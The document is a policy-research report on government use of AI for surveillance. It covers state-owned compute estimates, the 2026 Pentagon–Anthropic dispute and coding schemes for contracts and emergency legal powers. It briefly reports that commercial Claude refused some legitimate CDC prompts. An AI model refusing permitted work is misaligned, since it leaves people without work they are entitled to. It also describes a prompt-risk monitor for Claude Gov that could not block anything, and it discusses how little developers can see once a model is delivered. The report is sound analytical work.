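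Mass surveillance worked before large language models existed. In 2019 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of a phone app that police used in China's Xinjiang region. The system behind it combined personal records from many sources and flagged people for behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Officials then had to investigate those people and enter what they found. Most of the effort went into collecting data and sending officials to visit people, and a count of chips measures neither.

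AI could take over some of the reading and typing, but better software may also create more work for the police. Suppose a model reads the messages of a country's 10 million people every day to find 1,000 protest organisers, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 people a day. If two officers spend two hours visiting each of them, the visits take 50,000 officers working full time. At a fairly typical ratio of 300 police per 100,000 people, the country has 30,000. An agent could check each case again before a visit, using about 480 H100s in the earlier example, but the government would still need officers willing to make the arrests.

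## Compute owned by governments, militaries and security services

A security service needs only a few hundred chips to read a small country's messages, and many governments own computers with many more. Whether a government could use them this way depends partly on who runs them, often a contractor or a university.

### Who can give the operator orders

The table shows four arrangements. The speeds are rough estimates and assume that the operator obeys.

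| Arrangement | Example | Who can give orders | How quickly the use could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state owns and runs the machine | A security service's own data center | The head of the service | Hours |
| The state owns it and a contractor runs it | Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee | The US Department of Energy, through its contract | Days to weeks |
| A company runs capacity reserved for government | Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds | The agency, for the capacity it rents | Minutes for a new job, months for more chips |
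| A public research body runs it | Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol | The university; the government mostly through funding terms | Weeks to months |

The American national laboratories are the main example of government-owned computers run by contractors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory belongs to the Department of Energy, but the contractor UT-Battelle manages it (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025). The department could order the contractor to clear a machine for other work, but the laboratory's staff would have to carry out the order and the scientists using the machine would notice.

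Prior commitments can also slow a change of use. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a server with eight AI chips. Half of those hours go to the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the other half is for paid use by the chip designer AMD, which is co-investing in Lux, and by its partners, whose projects can run for up to five years. The department could redirect its own half much more easily than the half promised to others.

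An agency that uses a reserved cloud is a customer of the company that operates it. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) explains that such clouds run in dedicated facilities, with rules on isolation from commercial projects and on employees' nationality. Amazon's Top Secret cloud is also air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. Amazon's headquarters therefore probably couldn't switch it off remotely, but Amazon still operates it. The agency can start new jobs within its quota, but it needs Amazon's agreement to get more chips.

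More US security agencies are moving to this arrangement. In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, opened a classified cloud that it developed with Amazon, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centers accredited for secret intelligence work. But clouds described as "reserved for government" can have other users. Since June, defense contractors have been able to run their own classified work in the Secret regions that the Pentagon uses, according to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*.

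Governments have redirected research computers before. In March 2020 the White House set up a consortium that gave coronavirus researchers time on public and private supercomputers, and projects were running within weeks. The owners took part voluntarily, so this shows how fast computers can be redirected when their owners agree. Britain arranged state access in advance when it promised in 2023 to give priority on the national AI Research Resource to what is now the AI Security Institute.

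The technical obstacles are small. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, already runs language models from Google, Meta and OpenAI for researchers on its supercomputers (Jamison 2026, *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*). Secrecy rules are a bigger obstacle. Lux's security controls allow export-controlled data but not yet health records or data under the US arms-export rules, so a security service's own rules would bar it from using Lux for classified files.

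### The public share since 2019

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US Department of Energy machine at Oak Ridge with about 3,500 H100 equivalents. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, with 200,000. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that, across all the clusters it covers, companies' share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or was private with more than a quarter of its funding from a government. "Public" includes universities, so governments could directly command a smaller share than these figures show.

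Differences in spending explain much of the change. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, compared with $7 billion for Colossus. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold.

The true public share in 2025 was probably well below 15%, because the register covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and governments disclose more than companies do. The correction is

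true public share = recorded public share × overall coverage / coverage of public systems.

If the register held 15% of all capacity but half of the public capacity, the true public share was 0.15 × 0.15 / 0.5, or 4.5%. If it held all of the public capacity, the share was about 2%. Secret military machines would raise the share.

The largest public systems of 2026 don't suggest a recovery. The table lists several of those outside China, and two more that the Department of Energy has announced.

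| System | H100e | Owner | Operator | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, US | 44,000 | Department of Energy | Contractor at Lawrence Livermore laboratory | Mostly classified nuclear weapons work |
| Aurora, US | Under 44,000 | Department of Energy | Contractor at Argonne | Open science |
| Frontier, US | 14,600 | Department of Energy | UT-Battelle | Open science |
| Lux, US | 10,000 | Department of Energy, with AMD co-investing | UT-Battelle | Half Genesis Mission, half paid use |
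| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,400 | University of Bristol, with government money | The university | Research, including AI safety |
| JUPITER, Germany | 24,000 | EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body | Jülich research center | European research, some industry |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6,100 | State research institute | The institute | Researchers and companies |
| Abu Dhabi government cloud | 10,000 | Abu Dhabi government department | Oracle | Government and regulated industries |
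| Equinox, US (planned) | 25,000 | Undecided | Argonne | Genesis Mission science |
| Solstice, US (planned) | 250,000 | Undecided | Argonne | Genesis Mission science |

Most of these figures are conversions to H100 equivalents (H100e). Lux's 10,000 is based on its peak of 20 exaFLOPS at 8 bits. ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, and each counts as one H100e. So does each Nvidia GH200 in Isambard-AI and JUPITER. The figures for the planned machines and the Abu Dhabi cloud assume 2.5 H100e per chip. Frontier's figure is for 16-bit work and would be about half as large at 8 bits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* ranks El Capitan as the largest known public machine, at 22% of Colossus, so Aurora must be below it.

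Isambard-AI was the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource when it opened in 2025. The resource also includes an older machine in Cambridge.

The eight running systems together have at most about 158,000 H100e. That was about 1% of the world's stock in January 2026 and probably less than 0.5% by November, when Lux opened. Including smaller public machines and those in China would raise the share, but hardly to 15%.

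The Top500 is a poor guide to AI capacity here too, because it tests 64-bit calculation. Lux ranked 14th in November with about a sixth of Frontier's score (TechRadar, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*), but it has about 70% of Frontier's capacity for 16-bit AI work.

Solstice would be larger than all eight running systems combined. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the Department of Energy promised 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Solstice and 10,000 for Equinox, with Equinox due in 2026. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both as "in the planning stages". *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Argonne asked companies how to build and finance a center of 100,000 chips, with Nvidia as a partner. That center is probably Solstice or its successor.

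The state may not own Argonne's planned AI supercomputing center. Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) reports that Argonne wants at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months and has invited organisations to reserve capacity. If investors finance the center and reserve most of its chips, counting all 250,000 H100e as state-owned would badly overstate how much compute the Department of Energy could redirect.

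### Bounding secret holdings

Military and intelligence agencies rarely publish chip counts, but their purchases leave traces. Some of these give a maximum and others a minimum.

- **Procurement notices** give a minimum, because agencies don't publish their most secret purchases.
- **Facility power** gives a maximum for a site. The US National Security Agency's data center in Utah reportedly has about 65 megawatts. At 800 to 1,500 watts per H100e, including cooling, it could hold 43,000 to 81,000 H100e if it did nothing but AI.
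- **Vendor disclosures** usually give a minimum. Amazon and Nvidia plan to provide 100,000 chips for US government work classified at Secret or above. At 2.5 H100e each, that is 250,000 H100e.
- **Cloud contracts** give spending or power. Amazon also plans nearly 1.3 gigawatts for its government clouds, enough for 870,000 to 1.6 million H100e. That overstates the classified part because it includes a cloud for unclassified work.
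- **Budget lines** limit what an agency can buy in a year, provided that no other budget pays for its chips.

The Pentagon asked Congress for $29.5 billion in fiscal year 2027 for AI supercomputing under a programme called the AI Arsenal, which an official described as "government-owned AI infrastructure" (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti found another $12.3 billion for data centers and $4.2 billion for related equipment in the budget documents (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*).

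Dividing the largest item, $29.5 billion, by a price per H100e gives the number of chips. The second largest item is $12.3 billion for buildings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the cost of a data center without the computers at about $10 billion per gigawatt, so this would pay for 1.23 gigawatts.

| Basis | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Server price in the Supermicro smuggling case | $29.5 billion / $17,700 | 1.7 million |
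| Argonne's planned center | $29.5 billion / $24,000 | 1.2 million |
| Colossus | $29.5 billion / $35,000 | 840,000 |
| Buildings filled with B200s | 1.23 GW / 800 W | 1.5 million |
| Buildings filled with H100s, as at Colossus | 1.23 GW / 1,500 W | 820,000 |

The Argonne price comes from dividing $6 billion by 100,000 chips and then by 2.5. It is the least certain of the three, since the money may also cover buildings or may pay for only some of the chips.

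A reasonable central estimate is 1.2 million H100e. The rows agree to within about a factor of two, but the error is larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts its hardware cost estimates within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases, and applying that factor here gives a range of 400,000 to 3.7 million. Planners presumably sized the buildings for the chips, so the agreement between the chip and building estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

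The estimate covers only the chips that the request could buy, and excludes those the Pentagon already has or rents from Amazon. If Congress grants less, the number falls. RIA Novosti also lists $2.4 billion for classified "AI deterrence" programmes, which would buy another 100,000 H100e at the Argonne price if all of it were spent on chips. The intelligence agencies' compute is harder to bound, because the US government publishes their total spending but keeps most of the breakdown secret.

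### Whether a small state fleet matters

State-owned compute can seem almost irrelevant because private fleets are so much larger. Amazon alone plans to add two million Nvidia chips in 2027 and 2028, about 500 times as many as Lux has. A government with a budget can also rent from companies like Amazon instead of running its own supercomputer. On this view, analysts should focus on the companies and the government's power over them, and treat public machines as a minor part of national capacity.

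That is mostly right for training frontier models. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of El Capitan for about 14 months, and nuclear weapons scientists would be unable to use their machine until it finished. The point also holds for a contest with an opponent that has a large fleet of its own.

The argument fails for domestic surveillance, which needs little compute. At 116 H100s for every 10 million people, Lux in principle has enough compute to read the messages of 860 million people, more than twice the population of the United States. The 5,500 H100e needed to run agents that work as many hours as 200,000 officials would cost roughly $100 million at the Supermicro price. A country's security service could afford that without visibly changing the national compute total.

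Owning compute also means that fewer people can refuse to support a security service's work. A service that runs a downloaded model on its own chips has no cloud provider that could cut it off, as Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit. It still depends on its technicians and eventually on suppliers of new chips, but neither gives outsiders a quick way to stop the work.

This is less true of most machines in the table. Scientists at several laboratories would notice if Frontier stopped running their jobs, and Abu Dhabi's government would need Oracle's staff. A few racks that a security service owns and runs itself therefore deserve more attention than a much larger research computer, even though only the research computer appears in public registers.

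The Pentagon's request could weaken the case for ignoring state-owned compute, even when assessing capacity for frontier training. If 1.2 million H100e worked as one cluster, they could complete the Grok 4-sized training run in about 16 days. The Pentagon would still need people who know how to train such a model, most of whom work for AI companies. Unless it has both the cluster and the people, it has to get its frontier models from those companies.

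## Government contracts with AI developers

The price of a government's contract with an AI developer roughly indicates how much the government might use a model. The contract's other terms are better evidence of who controls that use, and a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic made an unusual number of such terms public.

### Terms that matter more than the price

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a special version, Claude Gov. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement in detail.

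The version of a model that a government agency uses affects which requests the model refuses. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one, permitting foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

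Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those bans. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. If an agency had broken the rules, Anthropic might have found out only from a journalist or a contractor.

How a government can use a model also depends on the network it runs on. A model on an unclassified network can help with paperwork and public information, while one on a classified network can help plan military operations.

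### The Pentagon's agreements of 2025

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years. OpenAI's agreement for prototypes was due to end in July 2026, but by then OpenAI had a separate agreement covering classified networks.

The Pentagon has since barred Claude from its work, and Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from the other three companies as replacements on classified systems. It is less clear what happened to Anthropic's agreement. Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company in March, but the government later argued in court that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal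 contracts.

### Two contested uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, during negotiations over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an official may lawfully read one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's. Anthropic also objected to Claude's use in weapons that kill without human supervision, because the model wasn't yet reliable enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

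The Pentagon held that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

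Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that the contractor was Palantir, a defense software company, and that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

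### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later observed that the threatened designation treated Anthropic as a danger, while the threat to use the Act treated it as essential to national security.

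Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. The same day, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended it on a shared platform.

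Removing Claude from military systems took much longer. In early March the Pentagon ordered its offices to do so within 180 days, by early September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the classified work would be moved by October, about seven months after Trump's order. In the meantime the military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

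### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth issued formal designations under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An adversary sabotages or subverts a national security system | Any person manipulates a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
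| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and both bans | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract and written, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. She also ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

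The appeals court had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law, but the majority read the 2018 law as not requiring a bad motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's power to shape each new version through training, which matters because the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever.

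This gives the supplier real control, because only the developer can supply the next version. But the same is true of any closed model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

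### Where the dispute stands

In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse listed as ongoing as of mid-November. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Other federal agencies may use Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Defense contractors may also use it for other customers.

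The exclusion may not be complete even within the Pentagon. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when Michael was asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he ruled out "war activities" and supply chain work. His answer did not exclude other uses. He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The California court found that Anthropic had insisted on banning only two uses, so Michael may have been describing the older policy or reading the two bans very broadly.

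### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI says the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. After criticism, it added more explicit wording on surveillance in early March.

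Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was writing about a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss. The two companies' written limits look similar, but OpenAI's mostly follow existing law and policy, while Anthropic's would have applied even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI also seems to have kept more technical involvement than Anthropic ever had, so the Pentagon apparently objected more to a supplier setting its own rules than to a supplier being involved.

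### A British memorandum

Britain's best-known agreement with OpenAI is much looser. In July 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding to explore using OpenAI's models in public services, investing in infrastructure and sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. The memorandum is not legally binding and sets no price, network or usage policy. It gave the government no way to make OpenAI build Stargate UK, a data center project that the company later shelved. Britain had signed a similar memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, so neither company has exclusive status.

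Actual use depends on separate contracts, such as the Ministry of Justice's agreement in October 2025 to provide ChatGPT to 2,500 staff. A British ministry in a dispute with a developer could stop buying from it, but could hardly threaten the company's other business as Hegseth did. The US government can also cut off a British ministry's access. When it barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no contract between Anthropic and a foreign ministry could have preserved that ministry's access.

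### A coding sheet for contracts

A researcher comparing such agreements could record six fields for each. They should code "not public" separately from "none", because an agreement with a secret termination clause is very different from one without a termination clause. The table covers Anthropic's work for the Pentagon as of January 2026 and OpenAI's classified agreement as the company described it in March.

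| Field | What to record | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Whether either side may deal with others | None; three other developers had similar agreements | None known |
| Use restrictions | Banned uses, and who wrote the rules | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, under Anthropic's policy; full policy not public | All lawful uses, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons; full contract not public |
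| Classified deployment | Networks and route of delivery | Yes, through partners' platforms | Yes, through the cloud |
| Supplier visibility | Whether the developer sees prompts or results | None | Some involvement by cleared staff; what they see is not public |
| Termination rights | Who can end or suspend service, and how fast | No technical shut-off; contract clause not public | OpenAI says it could end the contract after a breach; notice period not public |
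| Substitute suppliers | Developers that could take over, and how soon | Three on paper; replacement took about seven months | Google and xAI, while the Pentagon excludes Anthropic; time needed not public |

The last row affects how effective the use restrictions can be. Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could still use three other developers. If all four had refused, the government could still have run a downloaded open-weight model, which is good enough to read a population's messages. A developer's ban on surveillance can therefore deny a government the best model and delay its plans, but it can't by itself prevent the surveillance.

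### Why spending databases mislead

Public databases of government spending are the easiest way to find these contracts, but the amounts they list are poor measures of use. The Pentagon's agreements with four AI developers each have a $200 million ceiling, which is the most it may spend. When it announced OpenAI's agreement in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million, or about 1% of the ceiling. The four ceilings total $800 million, but if the other three agreements had started the same way, the Pentagon would have initially committed about $8 million across all four.

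Buying through a reseller can hide a government's purchase of AI. US intelligence and defense agencies first got Claude through a partnership with Palantir, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, and Claude Gov also reached the Pentagon through partners' platforms. Payments for Claude may therefore appear under a partner's name, mixed with payments for other software. Searching only for "Anthropic" could miss them, while counting the partner's whole contract would overstate spending on Claude.

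Other agreements involve little or no money. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US government for $1. The British memorandum would not appear in a spending database. Much of Anthropic's work on Mythos would not appear either, since the company says it devoted substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers".

A government can also have a great deal of leverage over a developer whose contract is small. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company told the court that the ban on contractors and the other measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

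## Legal powers to compel developers and data centers

Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions relied on a statute from the Korean War, not on the company's contract. Such laws let a government give orders even to companies it has never done business with. They are public, so researchers can compare them across countries. The powers that matter most for AI are those to make a domestic company:

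- hand over data
- give technical help
- put the state's orders first
- stop serving a customer
- surrender a facility
- hand over model weights

### An index of emergency powers

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, quantified a similar body of law. Their Index of Emergency Powers (INEP) scores 351 current and former constitutions on the powers they give a government in a state of emergency. It has six components, and higher scores mean more power for the executive.

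| Component | Points | What scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency | 0–2 | The government alone |
| Who must approve it | 0–3 | Nobody |
| Conditions | 0–3 | "Internal security" or "general danger" |
| Dissolving parliament | 0–1 | Allowed |
| Suspending rights | 0–3 | All rights |
| Censorship and expropriation | 0–3 | Both, without due compensation for property |

Bjørnskov and Voigt rescale each of the six components to run from 0 to 1, add them, and rescale the total to the same range. For example, a constitution might let a prime minister declare an emergency over internal unrest, but require parliament's approval and forbid dissolving parliament. The government could then suspend some rights and take property without due compensation, but not censor the press. The components would be 1, 0, 1, 0, 0.67 and 0.67, which gives an INEP of 0.56. Kenya's 2010 constitution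 scores 0.55, Hungary's of 2011 scores 0.71, and Ghana's of 1957 scores 0.14.

The first three components measure how hard it is to declare an emergency, and the last three measure what the government gains from declaring one. The distinction seems to matter, since *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022), a study of natural disasters, found that basic rights suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily.

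The INEP can't be used directly for AI because it leaves out ordinary statutes, which contain nearly all the relevant powers. It also tends to give vague provisions a low score. A constitution that vaguely permits the suspension of rights gets 1 point, while one that clearly permits the suspension of some rights gets 2. But where no court will hold an agency to a narrow reading, a vague law may give the agency more power than a precise one.

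### A coding scheme for AI companies

A coder first decides whether each of the six powers exists, using "clear", "arguable" or "none". "Arguable" means that competent lawyers could disagree, so the coder doesn't have to turn a vague law into a middling score. For each clear power, the coder then fills in seven fields:

| Field | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Court or legislature | Head of government or ministers | An agency or official |
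| Ground | A specific crime, war or disaster | An emergency | General security or defence |
| Outside approval | Always beforehand | Soon afterwards, at least in urgent cases | None |
| Time limit | One-off, or a court or legislature must extend it | The executive can renew it | None |
| Secrecy | Company may disclose the order | Government can ask a court for a gag | Automatic gag |
| Compensation | Company's costs or the price of its goods | Partial, or left to the government | None |
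| Reach abroad | Domestic only | Some foreign operations | Wherever the company operates |

If a law offers several routes to the same power, the coder scores the one that gives the government the most freedom, as Bjørnskov and Voigt do. The coder records the time limit on the order, not on the law that authorizes it. If a law doesn't mention secrecy or foreign operations, the coder enters 0 for that item.

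These fields work less well for model weights. A government can return a data center after 30 days, but nobody can be sure it has deleted every copy of the weights, so any order to hand them over is permanent in practice, whatever its time limit.

### The United States

Title I of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (DPA) lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before all others. The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. He doesn't need a court's permission and can delegate the power to agencies. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and individuals can face up to a year in prison.

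Coders should work from the statute, because even good summaries can mislead. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) states that the president can use Title I of the Defense Production Act only if he finds that a material is scarce and critical. The statute requires that finding only when he uses Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A coder who relied on the summary would record a much narrower power than the statute grants.

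The DPA once allowed the government to requisition property, but that power ended in 1953 and Congress repealed it in 2009. In April 1952, while the power was still in force, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government considered the DPA procedure too slow and relied on the president's own authority instead. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman needed authority from Congress. With the requisition power repealed, a president who seized a data center on his own authority today would probably have an even weaker case. Some older laws do allow the government to take over plants in wartime, and a full coding would include them.

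The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. He could order an American cloud company to drop a foreign customer, but the Act gives him no general power over the company's American customers. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it.

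The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored, when they receive valid legal process. The government usually needs a judge's warrant based on evidence of a crime to get the contents of customers' files. Intelligence agencies can obtain data in other ways under the laws governing foreign intelligence surveillance.

### The United Kingdom

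The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister issue warrants for communications and order "telecommunications operators" to build and maintain the technical means of access. That term is broad enough to cover cloud companies, but less clearly covers a developer that only trains models. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must approve a warrant beforehand or, in urgent cases, within three working days. Companies must not reveal the orders they receive.

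Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations, including regulations to requisition property "with or without compensation". The emergency must threaten serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security, and existing laws must be insufficient. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though the government can make new ones. The government didn't use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

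### China

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. Intelligence agencies can ask companies for help without going to court. The duty applies "in accordance with law", which some lawyers read as a real limit, but the law doesn't give a company a clear way to enforce it. Richardson and colleagues list China among the countries whose laws reach data that their companies hold abroad.

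China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, as originally passed, lets the state requisition civilian facilities and equipment. The legislature's standing committee normally decides on mobilisation. If the country faces a direct threat that needs an immediate response, the State Council (the cabinet) and the Central Military Commission can act without waiting for the committee's decision, but must report to it. The state must return what it requisitioned and compensate owners for direct losses under state rules.

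### The scores

The three countries look fairly similar if one asks only which powers exist.

| Power | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over data | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Give technical help | Arguable | Clear | Clear |
| Put state orders first | Clear | Arguable, in an emergency | Clear, during mobilisation |
| Stop serving a customer | Clear for foreign customers | Arguable, in an emergency | Arguable |
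| Surrender a facility | Arguable | Clear, in an emergency | Clear |
| Hand over model weights | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |

The United States and the United Kingdom each have three clear powers and China has four. If every arguable power counted, all three would have six. The differences are larger in the conditions attached to each power:

| Power and law | Trigger | Ground | Approval | Time | Secrecy | Compensation | Abroad | Total (max. 14) |
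|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: data (CLOUD Act, with a warrant) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| UK: data (Investigatory Powers Act) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| China: data and technical help (National Intelligence Law) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| US: state orders first (DPA) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| US: stop serving a foreign customer (IEEPA) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
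| UK: facility (Civil Contingencies Act) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| China: facility (Defence Mobilisation Law) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

The countries' ranking on data doesn't depend much on which fields are included. Without the secrecy and compensation fields, the scores would be 4, 6 and 10 out of 10. China's score for facilities is less certain because the National Intelligence Law also lets agencies requisition communications equipment and premises. If those terms cover data centers, the score rises from 7 to 10.

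The total measures how freely a government can use a power, not how much the power lets it do. Britain scores 4 for a power to take over an entire data center, while the United States scores 8 for a power to move to the front of a queue. Adding up a country's rows would therefore make little sense.

### Where careful coders could differ

The biggest disagreements about American law are over how far the Defense Production Act (DPA) reaches. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two demands the Pentagon might have made.

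The Pentagon could demand the same model without the contract's usage restrictions. It would argue that the product stays the same and that the Defense Production Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells, so the Pentagon is asking for a service that nobody can buy. The regulations let a company reject a priority order for a service it doesn't perform, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can override either refusal. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

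The Pentagon could also demand that Anthropic train the model to stop refusing certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, notes that some agencies believe they can compel companies to make things they don't ordinarily make, but he finds no clear statement of this in the Act. The government could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects, though that question is unsettled.

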